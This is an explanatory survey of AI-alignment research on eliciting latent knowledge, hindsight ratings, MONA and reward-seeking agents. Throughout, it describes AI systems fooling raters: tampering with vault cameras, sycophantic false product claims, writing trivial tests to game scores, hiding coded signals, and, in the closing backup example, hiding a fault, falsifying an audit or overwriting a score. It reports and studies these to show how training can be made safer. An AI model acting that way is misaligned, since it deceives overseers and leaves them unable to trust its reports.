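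The two give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, which covers all of the training data, but they give different answers about a swap that nobody could detect. If training produces the simulator, the owner gains nothing by asking it, because its answer only repeats what they would have concluded from the video. The search then again rewards plans that fool people.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse because training rewards a simulator for copying a rater's mistake and penalises a direct translator for giving the true answer. Even at an error rate of one in a billion, a billion labelled cases would contain about one mistake. Christiano and colleagues think developers could make errors rare enough, for instance by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong and by having another AI point out what the person may have missed. They therefore ask what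 kind of reporter training would produce if every label were right.

They study this as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the method yields a simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, so a counterexample isn't a forecast. They defend this harsh standard by arguing that a method which works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that some method survives the game at perhaps 50%.

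### Better labels and penalties

One way to separate the two reporters is to get labels from someone who knows more than the rater. Suppose a person runs the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the result. The camera's software may have a hundred flaws that people could find if they looked. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the answer wrong.

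But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people such facts, and then the reporter would simulate a better-educated person. The breaker replies that ordinary training may find useful patterns far more efficiently than they can be explained to people, so some of what the predictor has learned will always be impractical to teach.

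Another option is to penalise reporters that get their answers in suspicious ways. If the predictor is small, a penalty on complexity favours a translator over a simulator, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and a translator only needs to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. As the predictor grows, that mapping may grow too, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty may end up favouring the simulator.

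A penalty on delay has a subtler flaw, which is that it can favor the simulator. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, while a simulator seems to need the finished video. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is, so the simulator can answer first.

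Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about checking answers against one another. Suppose a vault stops a robber 1% of the time, and in another 1% of cases the robber succeeds but the vault tampers with the camera. An innocuous-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory, helps to corrupt the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned about this effect, which people haven't noticed.

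When the action occurs, the predictor predicts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't know about the memory trick would think tampering and a successful defence were equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, without this negative correlation.

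A developer could penalise the pattern, but the breaker counters with a simulator that adjusts its answers to hide it. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterargument is far from conclusive, because adjusting the answers might take more computation than translating honestly.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas, and it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. In Sam Marks's entry, a screen takes one second to go up in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until it rises between two frames and leaves no trace. The simulator's answer flips at that point even though the world has barely changed, so a penalty on sudden changes might detect the simulator. ARC replied that a predictor could store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes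 a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change suddenly.

Many other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by hiding coded information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

### Sensors that the system never learned about

Some readers of the ELK report preferred the more practical approach of keeping a few sensors out of training. The people who judge the diamond's safety would see these extra readings and might notice tricks that the main camera missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that this may only produce a better simulator, which predicts every sensor's readings and then works out what a person would conclude from them. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess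 where they are from what it knows of their owner's habits. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict what that sensor would read and include that too.

Critics objected that this assumes too much, because developers choose the training data. If all of it predates a sensor's installation and omits any record of the developers' plans, the system has never learned of that sensor and has no reason to fool it. This objection is persuasive for a particular microphone hidden behind a panel, but less so for microphones in general, because a system that knows much about people also knows that they build microphones.

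A stronger version of the proposal doesn't use a reporter. The developers score the search only on the main camera and compare that camera's readings with the hidden sensor's. Suppose one plan fools only the camera and another fools both. They get the same score, so the search isn't pushed towards the second plan, and if fooling the hidden sensor takes any effort that would be useful elsewhere, the search will choose the first. The two readings will then differ, which reveals the tampering.

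This means the hidden sensor no longer has to be undiscoverable, only irrelevant to the score. But the search may still find a plan that happens to fool it. A screen far enough from the wall blocks a hidden camera as well as the visible one, and a good fake diamond fools every camera. If there are dozens of scored cameras and a few hidden ones of the same type, a single trick that fools them all may even be the easiest. A hidden scale under the pedestal would be a better choice than another camera. A human thief is a separate problem, since the thief may want to fool every sensor whether or not the vault's AI has reason to.

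Hidden sensors also become less useful as a developer keeps testing new designs against them. Suppose that out of every 1,000 designs for the vault's AI, one guards the diamond, ten fool every sensor, including the hidden one, and the rest fool only the main camera. A developer who tests one design will almost certainly get an alarm, and can stop. A developer who keeps trying new designs until the alarm stays silent will end up with one of the eleven that pass, and ten of those only fool the sensors. Silence after many redesigns is therefore poor evidence that the problem is fixed, even though an alarm is good evidence that something is wrong.

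Others suggested asking about sensors that don't exist. Developers could place real sensors at random, train a model to predict a reading from a description of the sensor, and then describe sensors they never built. ARC doubts the predictions would mean much. A predictor that has learned which sensors exist might treat the description of a missing one as a sign that somebody has altered the data. And if the system would have found and disabled any real sensor in that spot, a disabled sensor's reading is arguably the right prediction. One critic suggested asking a geometry question instead, such as where the light passing through a certain pinhole would land. But developers would still need training examples with correct answers, and the model might learn to imitate whatever method they used to produce those answers.

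### Experiments and the delusion box

The owner could ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose a trick, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. ARC notes that there may be no experiment that works, because the first AI has also tampered with whatever would record the result or with the machines that would carry it out. ARC also notes that the experiment might itself do the tampering and produce evidence of a trick that never took place.

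A short experiment with an alarming result would be a reliable sign of tampering if revealing an old trick always took fewer steps than staging a new one. In ARC's counterexample, a system can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering so that the trick takes N steps to undo. A trick that took 200 steps to set up takes only 10 to undo, so the test catches it. One that took 1,100 steps takes 100 to undo, and someone could stage a false alarm in an untouched vault about as quickly. If the system spends still more steps on tampering, exposing the trick takes longer than staging the false alarm, and the test makes the robbed vault look safer than the untouched one.

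An AI could ruin sensors even if it depends on them itself, because it could build other sensors or hide the information it needs inside an innocent-looking video.

ARC compares a vault whose sensors nobody can repair to the *delusion box*, an older thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, from their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between an agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace any incoming observation with any other. Ring and Orseau asked which ideal planners would use it:

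- An agent that maximises reward uses the box, because its reward arrives with its other inputs and it can set that input to the maximum.
- An agent with a goal also uses it, if reaching the goal means observing certain things. It can show itself those things.
- An agent that tries to predict its next observation uses it to make its observations easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge about the world leaves the box alone, because observations that it wrote itself would teach it nothing.

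So an agent can have a goal other than reward and still delude itself, if its success depends only on what it observes. The SmartVault's search meets this condition because it scores each plan by the predicted video. If a direct translator supplied the score instead, covering the camera would not raise it. But in the SmartVault it is the owner who is deluded, while the predictor still represents what happened in the room.

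Another proposal was to use obvious tampering to identify hidden tampering. Someone who makes a camera show a false picture presumably has to specify the picture at some point. A small change to the same plan would make the camera show something absurd, such as a diamond floating in the air, which anyone could recognize as fake. Developers could then reject any plan that closely resembles an obvious trick.

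ARC answers with a plan that fails if it is changed slightly. The AI's first action is to install a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 would then shut the AI down instead of producing a visible trick. This example is contrived, and ARC offers it only as a possibility. A more ordinary example is a chaotic environment in which a change at step 17 alters what the AI can do at step 140.

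### Safe for the normal reason

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had shifted almost entirely to the approach described in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers collect cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, then look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict that appearance. When the predictor also predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies, and reject the plan if it doesn't. This approach doesn't require the system to answer questions.

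Normally a diamond looks the same from one camera frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason: the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would have an unusual history. It isn't clear that anyone could steal the diamond and have the picture stay the same for the normal reason.

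The method has to allow for some tampering in the training data. Suppose that in 97% of training cases the diamond looks safe because nobody came, in 2.9% because the vault stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because of a camera fault. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.2% of cases in total. They flag a new case if they can explain at least 99.8% of the training cases without using the reason behind the new one. A diamond that looks safe because of a camera fault is therefore flagged, since the other reasons explain 99.9% of the training cases. A successful defence isn't flagged, because without stopped thieves they can explain only 97.1%.

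If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as a clever new trick, and the method flags both. This is a serious limitation for an owner who bought the AI to think of defences that people wouldn't.

ARC suggests using two different sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the vault stops a thief, both readings look normal because the diamond is still there. If a robber fakes both readings, they don't share that cause. The method could therefore accept normal readings with an unfamiliar cause, as long as that cause produces them by keeping the diamond safe.

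All of this depends on a good definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations inside a large model. ARC had neither when it wrote the post, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible. It also thought that the AI models of the time posed hard problems of anomaly detection but no hard cases of ELK, so researchers could test the method before they needed it. (Researchers have since built benchmarks for detecting tampering.)

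### What the 2026 theorems rule out

ARC's counterexamples are stories about particular proposals, while Friedl, Ward and colleagues look for a general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which facts affect which others, what an agent can see when it decides, and what its score depends on.

Truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. In one example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get an offside call wrong and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes is also honest.

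Developers can't see what an agent believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can sometimes reward truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truth coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Within those limits, the result is encouraging, because an agent rewarded for correct answers does best by giving its own best guess.

The problem comes from the rater, whom Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning mistakes with a pattern that an agent can pick up, then every *robustly capable* agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected score however circumstances change.

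Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and gets 50 wrong, all because of the same subtle bug. An agent that correctly reports whether each program is faulty will match 950 of the labels, while an agent that predicts the engineer's labels can match all 1,000. If the 50 errors had been random, no rule could have predicted them, and reporting the truth would have been the best strategy.

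Theorem 5.1 follows largely from its definition of capability. If the score is agreement with the engineer, an agent that always gets the best score has to agree with the engineer's mistakes. Real training can produce an agent that scores slightly below the best. Christiano and colleagues argued that if a training method favoured honest reporters when the labels were perfect, it would still favour them when some small number of labels were wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, since an honest reporter would then fall a little short of the best score.

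Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong in some other circumstances, for example about programs with bugs too subtle for any engineer to find. Predicting the evaluator and reporting the truth then earn the same score throughout training. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it might produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general lemma about goals that are indistinguishable in training, and the reasoning is the same as for the two reporters in the vault.

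Theorem 5.2 shows that a method meeting its condition might fail to produce an honest agent. It gives no probability, so such a method could still produce honest agents 99 times out of 100, but it can't guarantee them. The theorem already assumes perfect labels, so more careful labelling can't provide a guarantee unless the evaluator could also be right about every case that comes up later.

Both results also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This leaves out the case that worried ARC most, in which a predictor's concepts don't match human ones. The assumption makes the problem easier, so an impossibility result proved under it is, if anything, stronger. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its score, which is reasonable for a system that labels code but not for one that can cover the camera.

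The theorem's most important restriction is indifference between solutions that score equally well. Learning algorithms generally favour some of these solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply to an algorithm that happened to favour honest agents, although a developer couldn't tell this from good scores alone. Developers can also create such a preference deliberately by looking inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which are meant to read a model's internal representations. ARC's penalties on reporters and its test for normal reasons are attempts of this kind, because they compare how two models arrive at the same answer.

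## What happens when harm appears after the rating?

In the diamond vault example, the predictor had information that the vault's owner lacked. When harm comes after the rating, nobody may have the relevant information yet. For example, when a user rates a chatbot's advice on pruning an apple tree, neither the user nor the chatbot can reliably predict how next summer's crop will turn out.

### A rating that contains a forecast

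Delayed consequences are a form of partial observation if we count the future as part of the episode. A rater who has seen only the opening steps gives a *foresight rating*, which depends on predicting what follows. The rater gives a *hindsight rating* after seeing the consequences, real or simulated.

The log in the CUDA example recorded what had happened, but a chatbot's advice also affects what the user expects. A chatbot can therefore get a better foresight rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful.

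Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this into a formula. A conversation ends, the user acts on it, and the user's utility depends on what follows. Let $s$ be the actual state of the world when the conversation ends (for instance, which features a television has) and $z$ the user's state of mind at that point. $EU(s,z)$ is the average utility that results when someone in state of mind $z$ acts in world $s$. The *foresight value* and the *hindsight value* average this quantity in different ways:

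$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_{s} b(s \mid z)\; EU(s,z) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_{s} P_W(s)\; EU(s,z)$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief, which the conversation has shaped. $P_W$ is the probability of each state according to a *world model*, here a language model that simulates outcomes. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot said affects $P_W$. The conversation still affects $EU(s,z)$, because a user who thinks a television is suitable will buy it.

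A made-up sale can show how this affects the chatbot's incentives, using the utility measure from Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase fails their requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 for a suitable set when the cheapest one costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

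Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution, the shop has one television, and its listing doesn't mention resolution. One in five such televisions has 8K. Buying it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so the customer should leave without buying it.

| The chatbot... | The customer... | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| admits that the resolution is unknown | leaves | 0 | 0 |
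| claims 8K and leaves the customer 95% convinced | buys | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Training on foresight ratings rewards the chatbot for the false claim. In the simulation, the television has 8K one time in five no matter what the chatbot says, so raising the customer's hopes only leads to a bad purchase.

The world model's mistakes still matter. If it put the chance of 8K at 60%, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would reward it again. Liang and colleagues point out that the AI has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, since its answers can't affect them. But training can favour answers that steer users towards whatever the world model overrates. The separation is also less complete in practice than in the formula, because the rater considers the simulated outcome together with the conversation, so a charming chatbot may still get a higher rating.

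How far ahead does hindsight have to look? Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees $N$ further steps, the part of the difference between two returns that the rater misses is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.4 after 30 steps. With γ at 0.99 it is still about 73 after 30 steps. If each step is a day, a month of hindsight therefore guarantees little to someone who cares almost as much about next month as about today. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes the rater sees are accurate.

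### Advice on televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots that advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger open model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. Some chatbots learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Others learned from ratings given after the customer had chosen an option and received some information about the result, such as whether the item met the requirement.

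In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B ended up with these scores under two training algorithms: PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization (DPO):

| Algorithm | Timing of the ratings | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

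With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. No customer can score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. If nobody had bought anything, the average would have been 0. In one conversation, the customer wanted 8K, and the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three options had it, when neither did. The chatbot with hindsight training said that none of them had it. Its average utility was 0.18, held down by cases where no option was suitable and the best possible score was 0.

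The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with Llama-2-7B itself, which simulated outcomes less accurately, true utility under PPO was 0.12, still far above −0.71. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after ordinary training on shopping and 0.50 after hindsight training on shopping.

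The experiments used small models, and each consequence depended on a single choice. Much of what the customers found out late was already true when they gave their first rating, since the chatbot's table listed each television's resolution. The experiments therefore test late discovery more directly than late harm. Determining whether a television has 8K is much easier in a simulation than predicting someone's health a year after they follow medical advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

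### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary training and one with hindsight training, on 200 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants could ask the chatbot about the price and the feature they needed, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

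| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, about 1. For the chatbot with ordinary training, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a high rating was no sign that the customer had made a good purchase.

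The study is good evidence that people fail to notice this kind of bad advice until they see the result. It is weaker evidence about real delays, because the participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had set and learned the outcome in the same session. Also, a language model, not the participants, supplied all the training ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that compared these two chatbots only on immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

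OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, alongside changes to memory and other features. The company believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The small group of users who tried the new model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

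The case fits because users' immediate ratings, which were part of the training signal, favoured a model that its developer judged harmful a few days later. But OpenAI gives no measurement of what happened to users afterwards, so we can't compare the case with the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 among the shoppers. OpenAI also can't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the rest of the update. And flattery is visible in the conversation itself, so a user who enjoys it may be misjudging what they can see, although the effects of an impulsive decision that the chatbot encouraged would come later.

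*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preferences in the training data rather than to a reward model that learned them badly. The analysis assumes an ideal version of training, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. If it applies to GPT-4o, collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have helped.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to a hindsight rating, but it takes longer to collect, and people can stay satisfied for months with advice that has harmed them.

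### Waiting for the real outcome

Waiting for the outcome works well for forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions about events in the news. The model was given only articles from before a cutoff date and estimated the probability of each event. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the outcome that occurred. This reward is highest on average when the model reports its actual estimate.

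On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size.

Turtel and colleagues didn't have to wait for outcomes during training, because the events had already happened and they could withhold the later news. This works because a forecast about an election doesn't change the election. Old records are less useful for training a system that acts, since they don't show what would have happened if it had done something else. A developer can wait for the consequences of the system's own actions, but these are slow to arrive, hard to attribute to particular actions, and open to tampering before anyone reads them.

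Attribution is hard even in short tasks. A common training method gives every action in a run the same credit for the result, so one late mistake can count against the good decisions before it. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) adjusts the credit after the run by telling the model how it ended and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. If one action's probability rises from 10% to 40% and another's stays at 50%, the first gets more of the credit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 96% of simulated household tasks, about 5 percentage points more than with an earlier method. The credit reflects how relevant an action looks in hindsight, not whether it caused the result. The tasks also lasted at most 50 steps.

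*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies much longer delays. In its simulation, an AI buys produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. If a delivery to a restaurant falls short, the restaurant may order less for weeks afterwards. The records also don't show what shoppers would have bought if shelves hadn't been empty. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 runs. Models wrote down the connection in 21% of those runs, but in only 4% did they both write it down and protect all their customers within three days.

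In an early attempt at training, Bansal and colleagues scored individual decisions about restocking onions. The scores rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell. The scoring rewarded large onion orders, which overfilled the storage rooms, and did not account for the delivery fees and cash that onions shared with everything else.

They then rewarded a 27-billion-parameter model according to its profit at the end of the quarter. They restored a recorded business to one of its last 30 mornings and let the model continue from there four times, with the same history and chance events each time. Any differences in profit therefore came from the model's decisions, which solves much of the attribution problem. A real wholesaler can't replay a quarter, however. On a business the model hadn't seen, it withdrew protection from customers an average of once per quarter instead of 5.8 times.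 Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 to 1 in 12. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain is uncertain.

### Approving one step at a time

The onion scores failed because they left out later effects. A developer can ask someone to predict those effects at each step instead of waiting for them. This is the idea behind MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method developed at Google DeepMind by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025).

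Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an *approval* score, which is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^{A}$$

The rater must give the approval score $r_i^A$ without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive covers only the current step. Training therefore doesn't push the MONA agent to set up later rewards, even in ways the rater would never have noticed, but the agent still has an incentive to impress the rater now.

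In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The score for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. The score for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

Suppose the task is to write a program that tells whether a number is prime, and all ten tests use prime numbers. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers yes will pass. Say that these easy tests earn 1 point and lead to a program that earns another, while varied tests earn 1 point and lead to a program that earns 0.6. Ordinary training counts the points for both the tests and the program, so it favours the easy tests, which total 2 points against 1.6. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it counts only the points for the tests, which are equal,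 so it does not favour the easy ones.

The ordinary agents learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. They scored high in training, but their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agents scored lower in training but did better on the thorough tests, although both groups were scored in exactly the same way at each step.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

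The third experiment is a small version of the tampered vault. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Using the original data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time. A MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

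That MONA agent learned from perfect forecasts. When Heath replaced them with a learned model of the rater, his best agent still never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and attributes the low figure to too little training. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

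MONA prevents an agent from learning strategies that the rater doesn't understand, which can lower performance by ruling out brilliant strategies along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder until it turned out to be excellent. A rater giving approval one move at a time would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for later systems whose tricks people might not detect.

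### Should the rater see what happened?

Liang and colleagues want raters to see the consequences, while Farquhar and colleagues want to withhold them. Much of this disagreement comes from the different failures they study. The television chatbot causes harm in a single answer by inflating a forecast. MONA doesn't prevent this, and Farquhar and colleagues say the same about sycophancy in general. Rating each of a chatbot's answers separately on how helpful it seems is already close to MONA, and it produced the −0.71 figure.

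The agent with the camera causes harm over several steps by changing how the outcome looks. Rating in hindsight doesn't protect against this if the rater sees the outcome only through the blocked camera. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related danger in the loan task by basing approval on what a separate, frozen copy of the decision-maker did with the rewritten application. The model learned to influence that copy through tone, and nationality began to affect the decisions again.

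They therefore rank approval methods by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest method, the rater approves only actions that fit a plan the rater could carry out personally. The next methods base approval on the rater's own prediction of how useful an action will be, then on a more powerful forecaster's prediction, then on simulated outcomes, and finally on real ones. Using real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods that depend more on outcomes generally produce higher scores but leave more room for cheating.

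Developers may have to rely on a forecaster simply because observing real outcomes is too expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose AI research experiments. Running every experiment would cost too much, so another language model uses records of real experiments to predict the result and supplies the reward. Unlike the world model in the television shop, which never needs to see the sales talk, this forecaster has to read the proposal, so a proposal could score higher merely because it sounds promising.

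Hindsight simulation works better for advice whose results are easy to recognise and simulate, such as whether a product meets a customer's needs. For an agent that can alter the evidence during a long job, the rater's forecast may be safer, provided the rater understands each step well enough to forecast its consequences.

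## How would agents that want reward, approval or the intended outcome each act?

Showing the rater more of the consequences changes what training rewards, but an AI's response also depends on what it has come to want. An AI that wants the diamond to be safe has no reason to put a screen in front of the camera, whether the owner rates it tonight or next year, but one that wants a good rating next year may want a more durable screen.

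### What each agent maximises

Suppose the three agents have the same knowledge and skill, so that they differ only in their aims. Each one predicts what would follow from every action open to it, and chooses the action with the highest expected value of a single quantity:

$$\text{intended value: } \max_a E[G \mid a] \qquad \text{approval: } \max_a E[V \mid a] \qquad \text{reward: } \max_a E[S \mid a]$$

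Here $a$ is an action, $G$ is the true return, $V$ is the rater's judgement and $S$ is the recorded score. The expectation $E$ is based on the agent's own beliefs, so an intended-value agent can still do harm if those beliefs are mistaken. The comparison assumes that the rater's values match what the designers wanted.

The approval aim must specify when the rater's approval counts. *Approval at rating time* is the judgement the rater forms when giving the rating. *Lasting approval* is the judgement the rater still holds later, after a year's use may have revealed problems. Defining approval as what the rater would think if they knew everything would make it the same as the true return.

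An agent that wants reward might care about its score in this episode alone or its scores over many episodes, so a description of its aim must specify the period. It must also specify which copy of the score the agent wants to raise. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an AI gains nothing in training by editing the score in a log file if the training algorithm uses a different copy. The reward agent described here wants to raise the score that the algorithm uses.

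### Four ways to handle a broken backup

Imagine an AI that looks after a company's computers. An update it installed has broken the nightly backups. A manager will rate its work this evening from its written report, and auditors will test the backups in a year. The AI has four options, with made-up values for illustration:

| The AI... | True value | Rater's view now | Rater's view a year later | Recorded score |
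|---|---|---|---|---|
| repairs the fault openly | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| hides the fault | −5 | 9 | −5 | 9 |
| hides the fault and falsifies the later audit | −8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| overwrites the score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Repairing the fault openly scores only 6 tonight because the manager reads about a mistake and an interruption to work. Hiding the fault looks like a day without problems until the auditors find the fault. Preparing a false audit takes time away from other work, which lowers tonight's score by a point, and it does more harm because the company still has no backups after the audit. If the AI overwrites its score, it leaves the repair undone, but the manager notices and asks someone else to do it, so the company ends up no better or worse off.

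The agent that wants the intended outcome repairs the fault, which has a true value of 8. The agent that wants approval tonight hides the fault, which gets an approval rating of 9. The agent that wants lasting approval hides the fault and falsifies the audit, because that leads to the best opinion a year later. The agent that wants reward this episode overwrites the score.

If the AI can't alter the recorded score, the last row is ruled out and the score always equals the manager's view tonight. The reward agent then hides the fault, just like the agent that wants approval tonight. If the AI can't falsify the audit either, the agent that wants lasting approval behaves just like the intended-value agent and repairs the fault, because 8 is better than −5.

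A hidden outcome can therefore make the intended-value agent act differently from agents that want tonight's approval or tonight's score. It can't distinguish the approval agent from the reward agent, because they choose differently only where the rater's judgement differs from the recorded score. In ordinary RLHF, judgement and score can differ without any tampering, because a reward model usually supplies the score. If a stock phrase raised the reward model's score but annoyed the people whose judgements the model was meant to imitate, a reward agent would use the phrase and an agent that wanted those people's approval would not.

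The agent that wants lasting approval is easier to deter than the table may suggest. Suppose the auditors uncover the falsification with probability $c$, and the manager then values it at −8. The agent's expected approval from hiding the fault is 9(1 − c) − 8c, which is higher than the 8 it gets for repairing it only if c is below 1/17. A 6% chance of exposure is therefore enough to make this agent repair the fault. The agent that wants approval tonight would hide it even if exposure next year were certain.

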